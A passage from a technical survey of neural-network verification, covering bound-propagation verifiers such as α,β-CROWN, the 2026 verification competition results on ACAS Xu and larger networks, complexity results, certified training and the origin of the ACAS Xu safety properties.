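A separate line of work produced CROWN, which also bounds each unit with linear functions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, credit it with making verification much more scalable while keeping the bounds reasonably tight. CROWN replaces the ReLUs with these linear functions, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the inputs alone that bounds the output. The highest value of that function over a box is easy to find, because it occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at the top of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the bottom. All of this is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once, can bound a large batch of boxes together.

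The upper line leaves no room for improvement once l and u are known, but the lower line does. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, and which slope is best depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the lower lines in the example have slopes a and b. The output is then at least

ax − bx = (a − b)x,

and the lowest value of this between −1 and 1 is −|a − b|. With a = 1 and b = 0, the bound is −1. With equal slopes it is 0, which is exact.

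α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. It starts from some choice and adjusts all the slopes together by gradient ascent, taking small steps in whichever direction raises the bound. The method closely resembles the way engineers train a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the slopes change. According to Ladner and colleagues, it improves the limits on the hidden units at the same time as those on the outputs. Every combination of permitted slopes gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any point without risking a false proof. Upper bounds benefit as well, because a negative weight in a later layer turns a unit's lower line into part of an upper bound.

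### Splitting on ReLUs

Splitting the input ranges suits the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. When there are many inputs, it works better to split on an undecided ReLU, as Reluplex did, and bound the active and inactive cases separately. Neither case needs approximate linear bounds for that ReLU.

Neurify does this with a solver for linear constraints. It picks the undecided ReLU with the most influence on the output and gives the solver the two cases. If the constraints cannot be satisfied in either case, the property holds. If the solver returns a possible counterexample, Neurify runs it through the real network, because the lines may have allowed values that the network cannot produce. If the counterexample is false, Neurify splits on another ReLU.

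These splits are hard to handle because the inputs for which a hidden unit is active do not usually form a box. The boundary cuts across the input box at an angle, or bends. A linear solver can handle such regions, but calling one for every case is slow. CROWN is fast because it works only with boxes, so on its own it does not account for the restriction that a split adds.

β-CROWN adds the restriction without calling a solver. The example shows the idea on a small scale. Take the case in which the first unit is active, and let the lower line for the second unit be flat at zero. The first unit passes on x unchanged, so the output is at least x. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, this gives a lower bound of −1. But the minimum is at x = −1, where the first unit is inactive, so it doesn't belong to this case at all.

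In this case x is at least 0. Subtracting a positive multiple of x can therefore only lower the bound, and

x − βx

remains a valid lower bound for any β of 0 or more. With β = 1 it equals 0 for every x, so the bound over the whole range rises from −1 to 0. β-CROWN gives each split its own β and tunes them by gradient ascent, along with the slopes. (Here the program could simply have trimmed the range of x. With a unit deep inside a network, there is no such range to trim.)

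*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines these methods on GPUs. It can also add linear constraints that rule out impossible combinations of cases, and for small networks it can pass the problem to an optimiser that handles yes-or-no variables. A step called Clip-and-Verify, new in 2025, discards the parts of a case that the bounds have already proved safe. In the same report, the developers estimate that this step more than halved the running time on one family of control problems.

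Researchers are still looking for better places to cut the input space. Li and colleagues run the network on sample points and then fit a regression tree, a series of cuts that separates points with different results. The resulting boxes tend to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, and CROWN checks each one. They want to calculate how likely a violation is when the inputs contain random noise. The boxes proved safe give a minimum for the probability that the property holds, and those proved unsafe give a maximum. On tests that included ACAS Xu, the method was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

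### Star sets and nnenum

Another group of programs uses star sets to track the shape of the possible values more exactly. A star set consists of a centre point, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far the set extends along them. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes the centre and the directions but leaves the limits unchanged, so the description remains exact. At an undecided ReLU, the program cuts the star in two and sets the unit's output to zero in the inactive part. In the two-unit example, this produces one piece in which the network's output is −x and another in which it is x, and both outputs range from 0 to 1.

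Exact tracking can create very many stars, so NNV, from Vanderbilt University, starts with approximate stars and uses the exact method only when they fail. If a property is false, the exact method can construct the complete set of inputs that violate it. In the 2026 competition, NNV proved 130 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, mostly in about 20 seconds each, and found all 47 counterexamples.

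nnenum, from Stony Brook University, also moves between several levels of approximation. Over the years its developers have added linear bounds similar to CROWN's, as Kaulen and colleagues report. In 2026 it proved all 139 properties, many of them in less than a second, but missed three counterexamples. It did this without a GPU.

### The 2026 results on ACAS Xu

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, and PyRAT (from the French research agency CEA) were the three programs that settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2026 within the limit of 116 seconds each. In the results of Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds or less for a proof and a third of a second for a counterexample. The hardest problems included property 2 on two of the networks. The three programs took between 13 and 18 seconds on one, and PyRAT took 25 seconds on the other.

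The six properties that apply to a single network show the change since 2017 most directly.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | ReluVal, 2018 | PyRAT, 2026 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 hours | 3.6 minutes | 3.2 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| 6 | 50 hours | 47 seconds | 10.3 seconds | 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | ran out of time | 2.6 hours | 1.8 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 11 hours | 40 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
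| 9 | 28 hours | 4.3 hours | 2.1 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| 10 | 5.5 hours | 11 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

The times in the table reflect differences in hardware as well as in methods. In 2026, each of the three programs ran on a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU, and Reluplex was not built to take advantage of either. The 2026 times also exclude the few seconds each program needs to start.

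Still, hardware cannot account for most of the difference. nnenum proved property 6 in 36 seconds on 64 virtual processors with no GPU. Even if Reluplex's 50 hours of work had been split perfectly across 64 equally fast processors, it would have taken 47 minutes. ReluVal's 47-second proof of the same property in 2018 is further evidence that hardware was not the main factor.

Two simpler entrants help show where the speed comes from. SuperSimple, which its author wrote as a baseline, looks for a counterexample with a gradient attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once on the whole region, without splitting it. It proved 54 of the 139 cases, all of them for properties 3 and 4, which confine the intruder to a narrow band almost straight ahead. It did not prove property 1, which covers every direction and heading, for any of the 45 networks.

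Agate does the reverse, combining plain intervals with repeated splitting of the input ranges. It proved 85 properties, but it proved property 1 for only three networks. So on the wide regions, good bounds without splitting failed completely, and splitting with crude bounds was nearly always too slow.

The results also settle cases that Reluplex left open. Property 1 holds for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false because the network sometimes advises a strong turn even when the aircraft are far apart vertically. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

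Of the 47 counterexamples, 39 are violations of property 2, which Katz and colleagues had considered acceptable. Another six come from checking properties 3 and 4 on three networks that were not part of the 2017 experiment. The remaining two are violations of properties 7 and 8.

### A verifier written with an AI coding agent

Vibecheck did not exist a year earlier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It uses nearly all the techniques described above, including star sets, α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, and branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers think their version of GPU branch and bound may be new.

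It came second overall in a competition whose problems go far beyond ACAS Xu. It scored 2,279 points in the main track, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,814. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it.

Bak, who directed the agent, also created nnenum and is one of the competition's organisers, so he knew the methods and the benchmarks well. But α,β-CROWN builds on a series of research papers going back to 2018, and a small team with an AI agent came within 3% of its score in two months. For networks as small as those of ACAS Xu, a lack of capable software is no longer an obstacle to a proof.

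## How the cost of proof grows with inputs and network size

The ACAS Xu networks are small, each with five numbers as input and 300 ReLUs. Adding inputs makes a proof harder by enlarging the space it has to cover, and adding ReLUs does so by multiplying the combinations of cases that can occur within that space. A network's parameter count, the usual measure of its size, is a poor guide to how much difficulty either one adds.

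### Cutting up the inputs

If a verifier cuts each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 10 parts, it has 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes to bound, which a modern program can do in seconds. The image classifier VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Cutting each of those into 10 parts would make 10 to the power 150,528 boxes. Even if each input were only cut in half, the number of boxes would have more than 45,000 digits.

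Dividing the input space into boxes and bounding the network's output on each one becomes impractical with far fewer inputs than an image has. If each input's range is cut into 10 parts, a machine that bounds a billion boxes a second would need about four months for 16 inputs and about 3,000 years for 20.

Real verification programs split the range of whichever input helps most, rather than splitting all the ranges evenly, but in an image no single input helps much. Suppose an output's interval is too wide and every input contributes equally to its width. Halving the range of one input narrows the interval by 10% if there are five inputs, but by only about 0.0003% if there are 150,528.

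Proofs about image classifiers therefore usually start from a very small region. They establish local robustness around one given image. A typical distance is 1/255, where each brightness value may rise or fall by one of the 255 steps on its scale. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the region covers about one part in 10 to the power 6,468 of all possible images. ACAS Xu property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of all possible encounters, property 3 covers one part in 40 million, and property 7 covers all of them. (The comparison is a little unfair to the image proofs, since nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would ever record.)

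The ACAS Xu properties describe types of encounter, such as an intruder straight ahead and closing fast, whereas a local robustness proof for an image classifier covers only one photograph and slight variations of it. Each new photograph needs its own proof.

Regions defined by physical movement can be just as small. The MetaRoom problems in the 2026 verification competition concern networks that recognise objects in a room while the camera moves slightly. Ladner and colleagues give examples of these movements, including a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

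### Undecided ReLUs and the link to 3-SAT

When a network has too many inputs for the verifier to divide up the input space, the verifier splits on undecided ReLUs instead. With k undecided ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of cases, so 20 can produce about a million, and each additional one can double that.

Bounds usually eliminate most of these combinations, but there is good reason to think no method can do so for every network. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to determine whether some choice of values makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also provide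 fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of research have found none.

The translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. To negate a variable x, the network computes 1 − x. For a clause with the three values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three values are 0, y is 0. If one of them is 1, the expression inside the maximum is 0, and if two or three are 1, it is negative. In either case the ReLU returns 0 and y is 1. The network adds the results for all the clauses. With 200 clauses, the output can reach 200 only if some choice of values satisfies every clause, so a verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches 200 has solved the 3-SAT problem.

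One difficulty is that a network accepts any number between 0 and 1, so an input can be half true. Take two contradictory clauses, "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x". At x = 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so the network counts both clauses as satisfied. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by computing

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 the result is 0, which the requirement allows.

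Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that this part of the proof was flawed and repaired it. The check works if the result has to equal ε, which happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which must show that a proposed solution is easy to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but gave no reason why the input should have a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which case each ReLU is in, which leaves only a linear problem.

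The original claim was right, and Sälzer and Lange also showed that verification remains this hard even for networks with one hidden layer, one output, and weights and biases that take only three different values. But the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs and weights there are.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many actual problems are much easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, yet α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright each gave the right answer for all 100 networks, with about 100 seconds per problem. PyRAT, which had settled every ACAS Xu problem, proved unsatisfiability for only 39 of the 50 formulas that have no solution.

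### What a small number of inputs saves

With few inputs, most combinations of ReLU cases cannot occur. In a network with one input and a single hidden layer of 50 ReLUs, each ReLU switches at one point on the input line. The 50 points divide the line into at most 51 pieces, so at most 51 of the 2⁵⁰ combinations can occur. With five inputs, each ReLU switches along a flat boundary, and 50 boundaries divide the input space into at most 2.4 million pieces. With 50 inputs, all 2⁵⁰ combinations are possible.

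Each further layer can divide every existing piece again. For the six layers of an ACAS Xu network, this puts the ceiling at about 10³⁸ pieces, compared with 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases for 300 independent ReLUs. In general, the number of pieces grows no faster than

n^(h·d),

where n is the number of units per layer, h the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. A program could in principle list all the pieces and check each one. For ACAS Xu, h·d is 30, so doubling the width of the layers could multiply the number of pieces by a billion.

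A better method would keep d out of the exponent, so that the number of inputs set only a fixed multiplier and the running time grew moderately with the size of the network. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that no such method exists, even for networks with one hidden layer. It takes the problem of picking one person from each of k groups so that all k know one another, and translates it into a question about a network whose number of inputs grows only in proportion to k. A verifier that was fast for every network with few inputs would therefore also be fast at finding small groups of mutual acquaintances in huge populations, which computer scientists widely believe is impossible.

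Depth can make the problem hard even with a single input. The function

2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0. Feeding its output into another copy of itself gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and 100 copies give 2¹⁰⁰ straight pieces, enough for one piece for every way of setting 100 true-or-false variables. Froese and colleagues proved that verification with one input is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, if there is no limit on the number of layers. So having five inputs did not guarantee that the ACAS Xu networks would be easy to verify. It also helped that they have only six hidden layers and that their training produced fairly smooth scores.

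In a September 2026 version of their paper, Froese and colleagues also concluded that listing all the pieces is essentially the best possible method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Froese and colleagues' conditional result still holds, but because the hypothesis is false, it no longer shows that listing the pieces is optimal. Much faster methods may exist for networks with few inputs.

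But the refutation does not supply such a method, and the other hardness results still hold. Verification is still NP-complete, because the translation from 3-SAT never used the hypothesis, and nobody knows whether NP-complete problems have fast solutions. The translation from the acquaintance problem also still holds. The hypothesis would have implied that the acquaintance problem is hard, so the refutation removes one of the main reasons to believe that it is, but does not disprove it.

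A faster algorithm for 3-SAT would not automatically make a faster verifier. To use one, the verifier would have to encode the network's arithmetic bit by bit as a 3-SAT formula. An ACAS Xu network performs 13,000 multiplications, and multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes roughly a thousand logical steps, so the formula would have about 13 million variables. Even an algorithm that needed only 2^√n steps for n variables would take about 2³⁶⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU cases in the original problem.

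### Larger networks in the 2026 competition

The competition gives a more practical picture, since its networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million (VGG-16). The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. "Refuted" means that the program found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
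|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 95% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99% |
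| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The image generators are the most useful comparison with ACAS Xu. Each network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The largest network has about 5,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but it has only five inputs, so the verifier can split their ranges into smaller pieces. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems,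 although the ranges are small and a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

The lattice networks are further evidence that networks with many parameters can still be verified. The largest have 67 million parameters and two inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved properties of them in under eight seconds each. But they are artificial test cases in which many of the weights are zero, so they are easier to verify than their parameter counts suggest.

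VGG-16 has by far the most parameters and inputs in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. This was possible because of the input regions, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 values. Each unit in VGG-16's first layer takes input from a three-by-three patch of pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The rest keep a single exact value, so the verifier has nothing to decide about them. Fifteen of the proofs took between 9 and 26 seconds. The other three took about 18 minutes each, probably because they allowed many more pixels to change. Ladner and colleagues do not state how large the changes are, but they are probably small, since the proofs succeeded.

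The traffic-sign result is mostly a failure of the networks rather than of verification. The networks are binarised, which means their weights are restricted to +1 and −1 to save memory, and their units jump from one value to another instead of changing gradually. The problems let every pixel value change by between 1 and 15 brightness steps. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 36 of the 45 cases, usually within about five seconds, so those 36 properties are false and no verifier could have proved them. The nine unsettled cases are probably mostly ones with the smallest permitted change, where counterexamples are rarer.

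The results for vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, need more careful interpretation. These networks are harder to bound because they multiply values that both depend on the input, in addition to using ReLUs. The two in the competition have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in about a second each, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123 with a limit of 100 seconds.

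ACT's result is hard to believe, and the 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are a more credible figure. ACT solved only 49 of 200 problems on the CIFAR-100 networks, and elsewhere in the competition the organisers recorded 10 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The transformer problems would not expose such errors, because the people who compiled them had removed nearly every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample. A program that answered "proved" every time could therefore get full marks on them.

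Another set of problems tests for this kind of error by hiding counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. Even α,β-CROWN gave one answer on these problems that the organisers marked as wrong, and NeuralSAT gave eight. A proof that mattered for nuclear warning would need to be checked independently, as the certificates that Marabou produces for ACAS Xu can be.

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the networks, because each group of problems had different authors and time limits. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems, for instance, exclude images that basic CROWN could verify, which makes their networks look harder to verify than they are. But the table does show that parameter count is not the main obstacle. Networks with tens of millions of parameters were manageable when few inputs could vary or the permitted changes were small, while more than a third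 of the problems for transformers with about 70,000 parameters went unsolved.

The number of undecided ReLUs is a better guide, because it reflects the region as well as the network. Relusplitter, a program from George Mason University, demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. Suppose that a unit's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always active. The expression

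max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are undecided. The inputs, the property and the answers are the same as before, and the verifier has two more ReLUs to worry about. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck nevertheless solved all 120 problems in that group, which included some of the original networks. PyRAT solved 94.

### Certified accuracy and what it costs

The usual overall measure for an image classifier is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness at a stated distance. Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to score poorly because small, deliberate changes to an image can fool them and because the verifier's bounds for them are loose.

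Certified training addresses both problems by using the bounds during training. For each training image, the program computes intervals for the whole neighbourhood, uses them to calculate the worst the network could do, and adjusts the weights to improve that worst case. Plain intervals are crude, but training can change the network until they work well, partly by keeping the inputs to more ReLUs away from zero.

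Training on the intervals alone costs a lot of accuracy, so recent methods mix in a second measure. The method behind the competition's networks, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − w)·(error on the worst image that an attack finds) + w·(worst error that the intervals allow),

with a weight w between 0 and 1. A small w favours accuracy, and a large one favours networks that are easy to verify.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way, which they call state of the art. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. For each network, α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

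| Images and permitted change | Width | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

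At 8/255, each brightness value can change by about 3% of its range, which people barely notice. The normal-width network gets 43 out of 100 CIFAR-10 images wrong before anyone tampers with them. Of the 57 it gets right, only 35 are proved. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these images correctly, so getting the guarantee means losing a lot of accuracy.

Faster verifiers would not help much at this distance. Even if every image on which the verifier ran out of time turned out to be robust, certified accuracy would rise only from 35.5% to 36.8%. The verifier has found counterexamples for nearly all the remaining images that the network classifies correctly. Raising certified accuracy much further would take better training to make the network more robust.

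At 2/255, the verifier limits how much accuracy can be certified. The wide network is slightly more accurate than the normal one, but its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower. The share of images on which the verifier ran out of time was also almost eight points higher for the wide network, so that network may be just as robust and only harder to verify. This comparison is better evidence about size than the one between different competition problems, because the two networks share the same images, permitted change and general design. The extra width more than doubled the share of unsettled images at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255, perhaps because training for larger neighbourhoods leaves fewer undecided ReLUs.

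Across the six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 images undecided after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing.

Certified accuracy also brings back some of the uncertainty that formal verification was meant to remove. The proof for each image is exact, but the 35.5% is an average over a test set, so it is weak evidence about images from a different source. Nobody knows whether a new image can be certified until a verifier has checked it. Even then, the proof shows only that small changes to the image will not alter the label, which may itself be wrong.

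### Guarantees based on random sampling

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of network size because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If the original image changes slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still largely overlaps with the old one, so a label that had a large enough majority must remain the most common.

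Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the exact distance in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the label cannot change within a distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. That is a much larger task than CIFAR-10, and they used a full-sized network.

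However, the distance is not comparable with the figures of 8/255 or 1/255, because it is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A distance of 0.5 allows a single value to change by half the brightness range, but if all 150,528 values change equally, each can change by only about a third of one brightness step.

The guarantee also differs from a formal proof. It applies to the majority vote and not to the network itself, which may still change its answer for a particular image nearby. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from a sample. With 100,000 noisy copies it can typically do so at 99.9% confidence, so up to one guarantee in a thousand may rest on an estimate that is too high. More copies can reduce that risk, but each one requires another run of the network, and a warning system has only minutes to reach an answer.

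NNV and its successor n2v offer another statistical method, conformal prediction, for networks too large for their exact methods. It runs the network on sample inputs and uses the results to set limits that new outputs will fall within, with a stated probability. That probability applies to new inputs drawn in the same way as the samples, which excludes inputs chosen by an attacker. A formal proof covers every input in its region, including any an attacker chooses.

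## Where the ACAS Xu specifications came from

A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes, which someone has to specify. Specifying properties for the ACAS Xu networks was unusually easy because the inputs are physical quantities with known limits and the lookup table already holds an answer for every situation it lists. Even so, some of the properties were too strict, and others covered behavior that has little to do with safety.

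### Ten properties with physical units

Katz and colleagues wrote the ten properties to check three kinds of behaviour. The networks should not advise unnecessary turns, should give the same advisory throughout a region where only one makes sense, and should not advise strong turns when the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for a long time.

The researchers illustrated the second kind with an overhead map of a head-on encounter, which colours each possible position of the intruder by the network's best advisory. Such a map has large patches of a single colour, and an engineer can turn a patch into a property by writing down its edges in feet and radians.

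It also helped that two of the five researchers, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on the networks and knew how the system was supposed to behave. Dynamic programming had computed the right advisory for each situation from the encounter model and its penalties, so nobody had to choose advisories by hand. The designers made difficult judgements, such as how many needless turns to accept to prevent one collision, only once, when they set a few numerical penalties.

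Four of the properties illustrate the result, with the exact limits from the paper's appendix. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. Positive angles are to the left, and COC stands for "clear of conflict".

| | Property 2 | Property 5 | Property 7 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous advisory | any except COC | COC | COC | weak left |
| τ | any | 0 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
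| ρ | at least 55,947.691 | 250 to 400 | 0 to 60,760 | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | any | 0.2 to 0.4 | any | −π to −0.75π |
| ψ | any | −π to −π + 0.005 | any | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| v_own | at least 1,145 | 100 to 400 | 100 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| v_int | at most 60 | 0 to 400 | 0 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Requirement | COC does not have the highest (worst) score | strong right has the lowest score | neither strong turn has the lowest score | COC or weak left has the lowest score |

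In Property 5, the intruder is at about the same altitude as the ownship, a few hundred feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The ownship should turn hard right, away from the intruder.

In property 8, the intruder is behind the ownship and to the right, flying in roughly the same direction. The aircraft will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds, so the network should either continue the weak left turn or cancel it.

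Properties 1 and 2 both cover an intruder more than nine nautical miles away, with the ownship in the fastest 5% of its speed range and the intruder in the slowest 5% of its own. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. This limit is harder to interpret than a distance or a speed because the score is an expected penalty. Katz and colleagues don't explain why they chose it.

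### When a counterexample is not a fault

Katz and colleagues accepted the violations of property 2 on 35 of 36 networks because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. If a turn is already under way, a network may keep advising it even though the intruder is far away.

This is a reasonable explanation, but it came after the result and does not cover all the known violations. The 2026 competition included nine networks that the 2017 experiment left out, those whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". At most 35 of the competition's 39 violations can come from the 36 networks tested in 2017, so at least four come from networks with no turn under way. In those networks, a preference for repeating the previous advisory would favour "clear of conflict", so something else must have made it the worst option.

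The violations may still be harmless. An ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second covers 56,000 feet in under 50 seconds, so if the slow intruder is straight ahead, an early turn is not absurd. That speed is also above the limit in the 2020 ACAS Xu standard, which, as Christensen and colleagues note, caps ground speed at 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Properties 1 and 2 therefore apply only at speeds above that cap. The prototype predates the standard, so this was not a mistake at the time, but it shows that even physical limits can change between a proof and the system that goes into service.

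Property 3, which concerns an intruder coming head-on, has a different weakness. Satisfying it would hardly ever prevent a collision. The two aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. ACAS Xu updates its advisory about once a second. Even if the ownship began a strong turn immediately, it would move only about 20 feet sideways before they met. The property is still a good check on the network, because a network that advised "clear of conflict" here would clearly be defective.

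The competition has also applied some properties beyond their original scope. Katz and colleagues did not apply properties 3 and 4 to the three networks for which the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and τ is 60, 80 or 100 seconds. They gave no reason, but the likely one is that no turn is needed, because the aircraft will pass each other within seconds and stay at safely different altitudes for at least a minute. The competition checks these networks against both properties anyway, and the networks are probably behaving correctly in all six of the resulting counterexamples.

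Checking property 8 did uncover a fault in the network, whose advisory differed from the table's. Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining the network, but the benchmark still uses the original, so verifiers find the same fault every year.

A counterexample therefore proves only that a network and a property conflict. The researchers chose the network over property 2 but kept property 8, a decision the table supported.

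### Monotonicity and isomorphism

The 2026 competition included two new sets of ACAS Xu problems. In the results Ladner and colleagues report, all 50 monotonicity queries were false, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each found a counterexample to every one. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 isomorphism queries and refuted the other four.

Both sets compare two runs of a network, or runs of two networks. The competition's original query language could not express such comparisons. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) defines a replacement that can express more kinds of property and has a precise syntax and meaning, which the first version lacked. Until then, each verifier read queries with its own program, and these programs differed slightly in what they accepted.

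A monotonicity property requires an output to move in only one direction as an input increases. For example, "clear of conflict" might have to become more attractive, or at least no less so, as the intruder gets farther away. Lower scores are better, so for two distances ρ₁ ≤ ρ₂, with the other four inputs unchanged, the requirement would be

COC score at ρ₂ ≤ COC score at ρ₁.

The organisers had not received a description of the benchmark when they published the results, so it is unclear which inputs and outputs the queries use or whether they tolerate small deviations.

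If the queries have this form, 50 failures out of 50 are unsurprising and not very alarming. The networks learned to approximate the table's scores, and nothing in their training prevented small fluctuations in their outputs. A rise of a hundredth of a point in a score would violate the property even if the advisory stayed the same.

It also isn't obvious that a safe system should be monotonic. When two aircraft are about to pass, it may be too late for a turn to help, but at a slightly greater distance a turn could still prevent a collision. The best advisory could then change from "clear of conflict" to a turn as the distance grows. Comparing neighbouring entries in the lookup table would show whether the original logic is monotonic. If it isn't, a monotonic network would reproduce the table less accurately.

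The name of the isomorphism benchmark suggests that it compares networks with the same structure, probably to establish that they give the same or nearly the same outputs. Engineers need that guarantee when they retrain a network, round its weights to save memory or convert it to run on different hardware. But the guarantee only covers how closely a copy matches the original, so a perfect copy of a faulty network has the same faults.

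### Safety Nets

The ten properties cover only parts of the input space, and most of them only rule out some of the advisories. The lookup table is a much more complete specification because it gives the right advisory for every situation it lists. A Safety Net uses the table to correct the network. Its system uses the network where the network is known to agree with the table, and uses stored table entries everywhere else.

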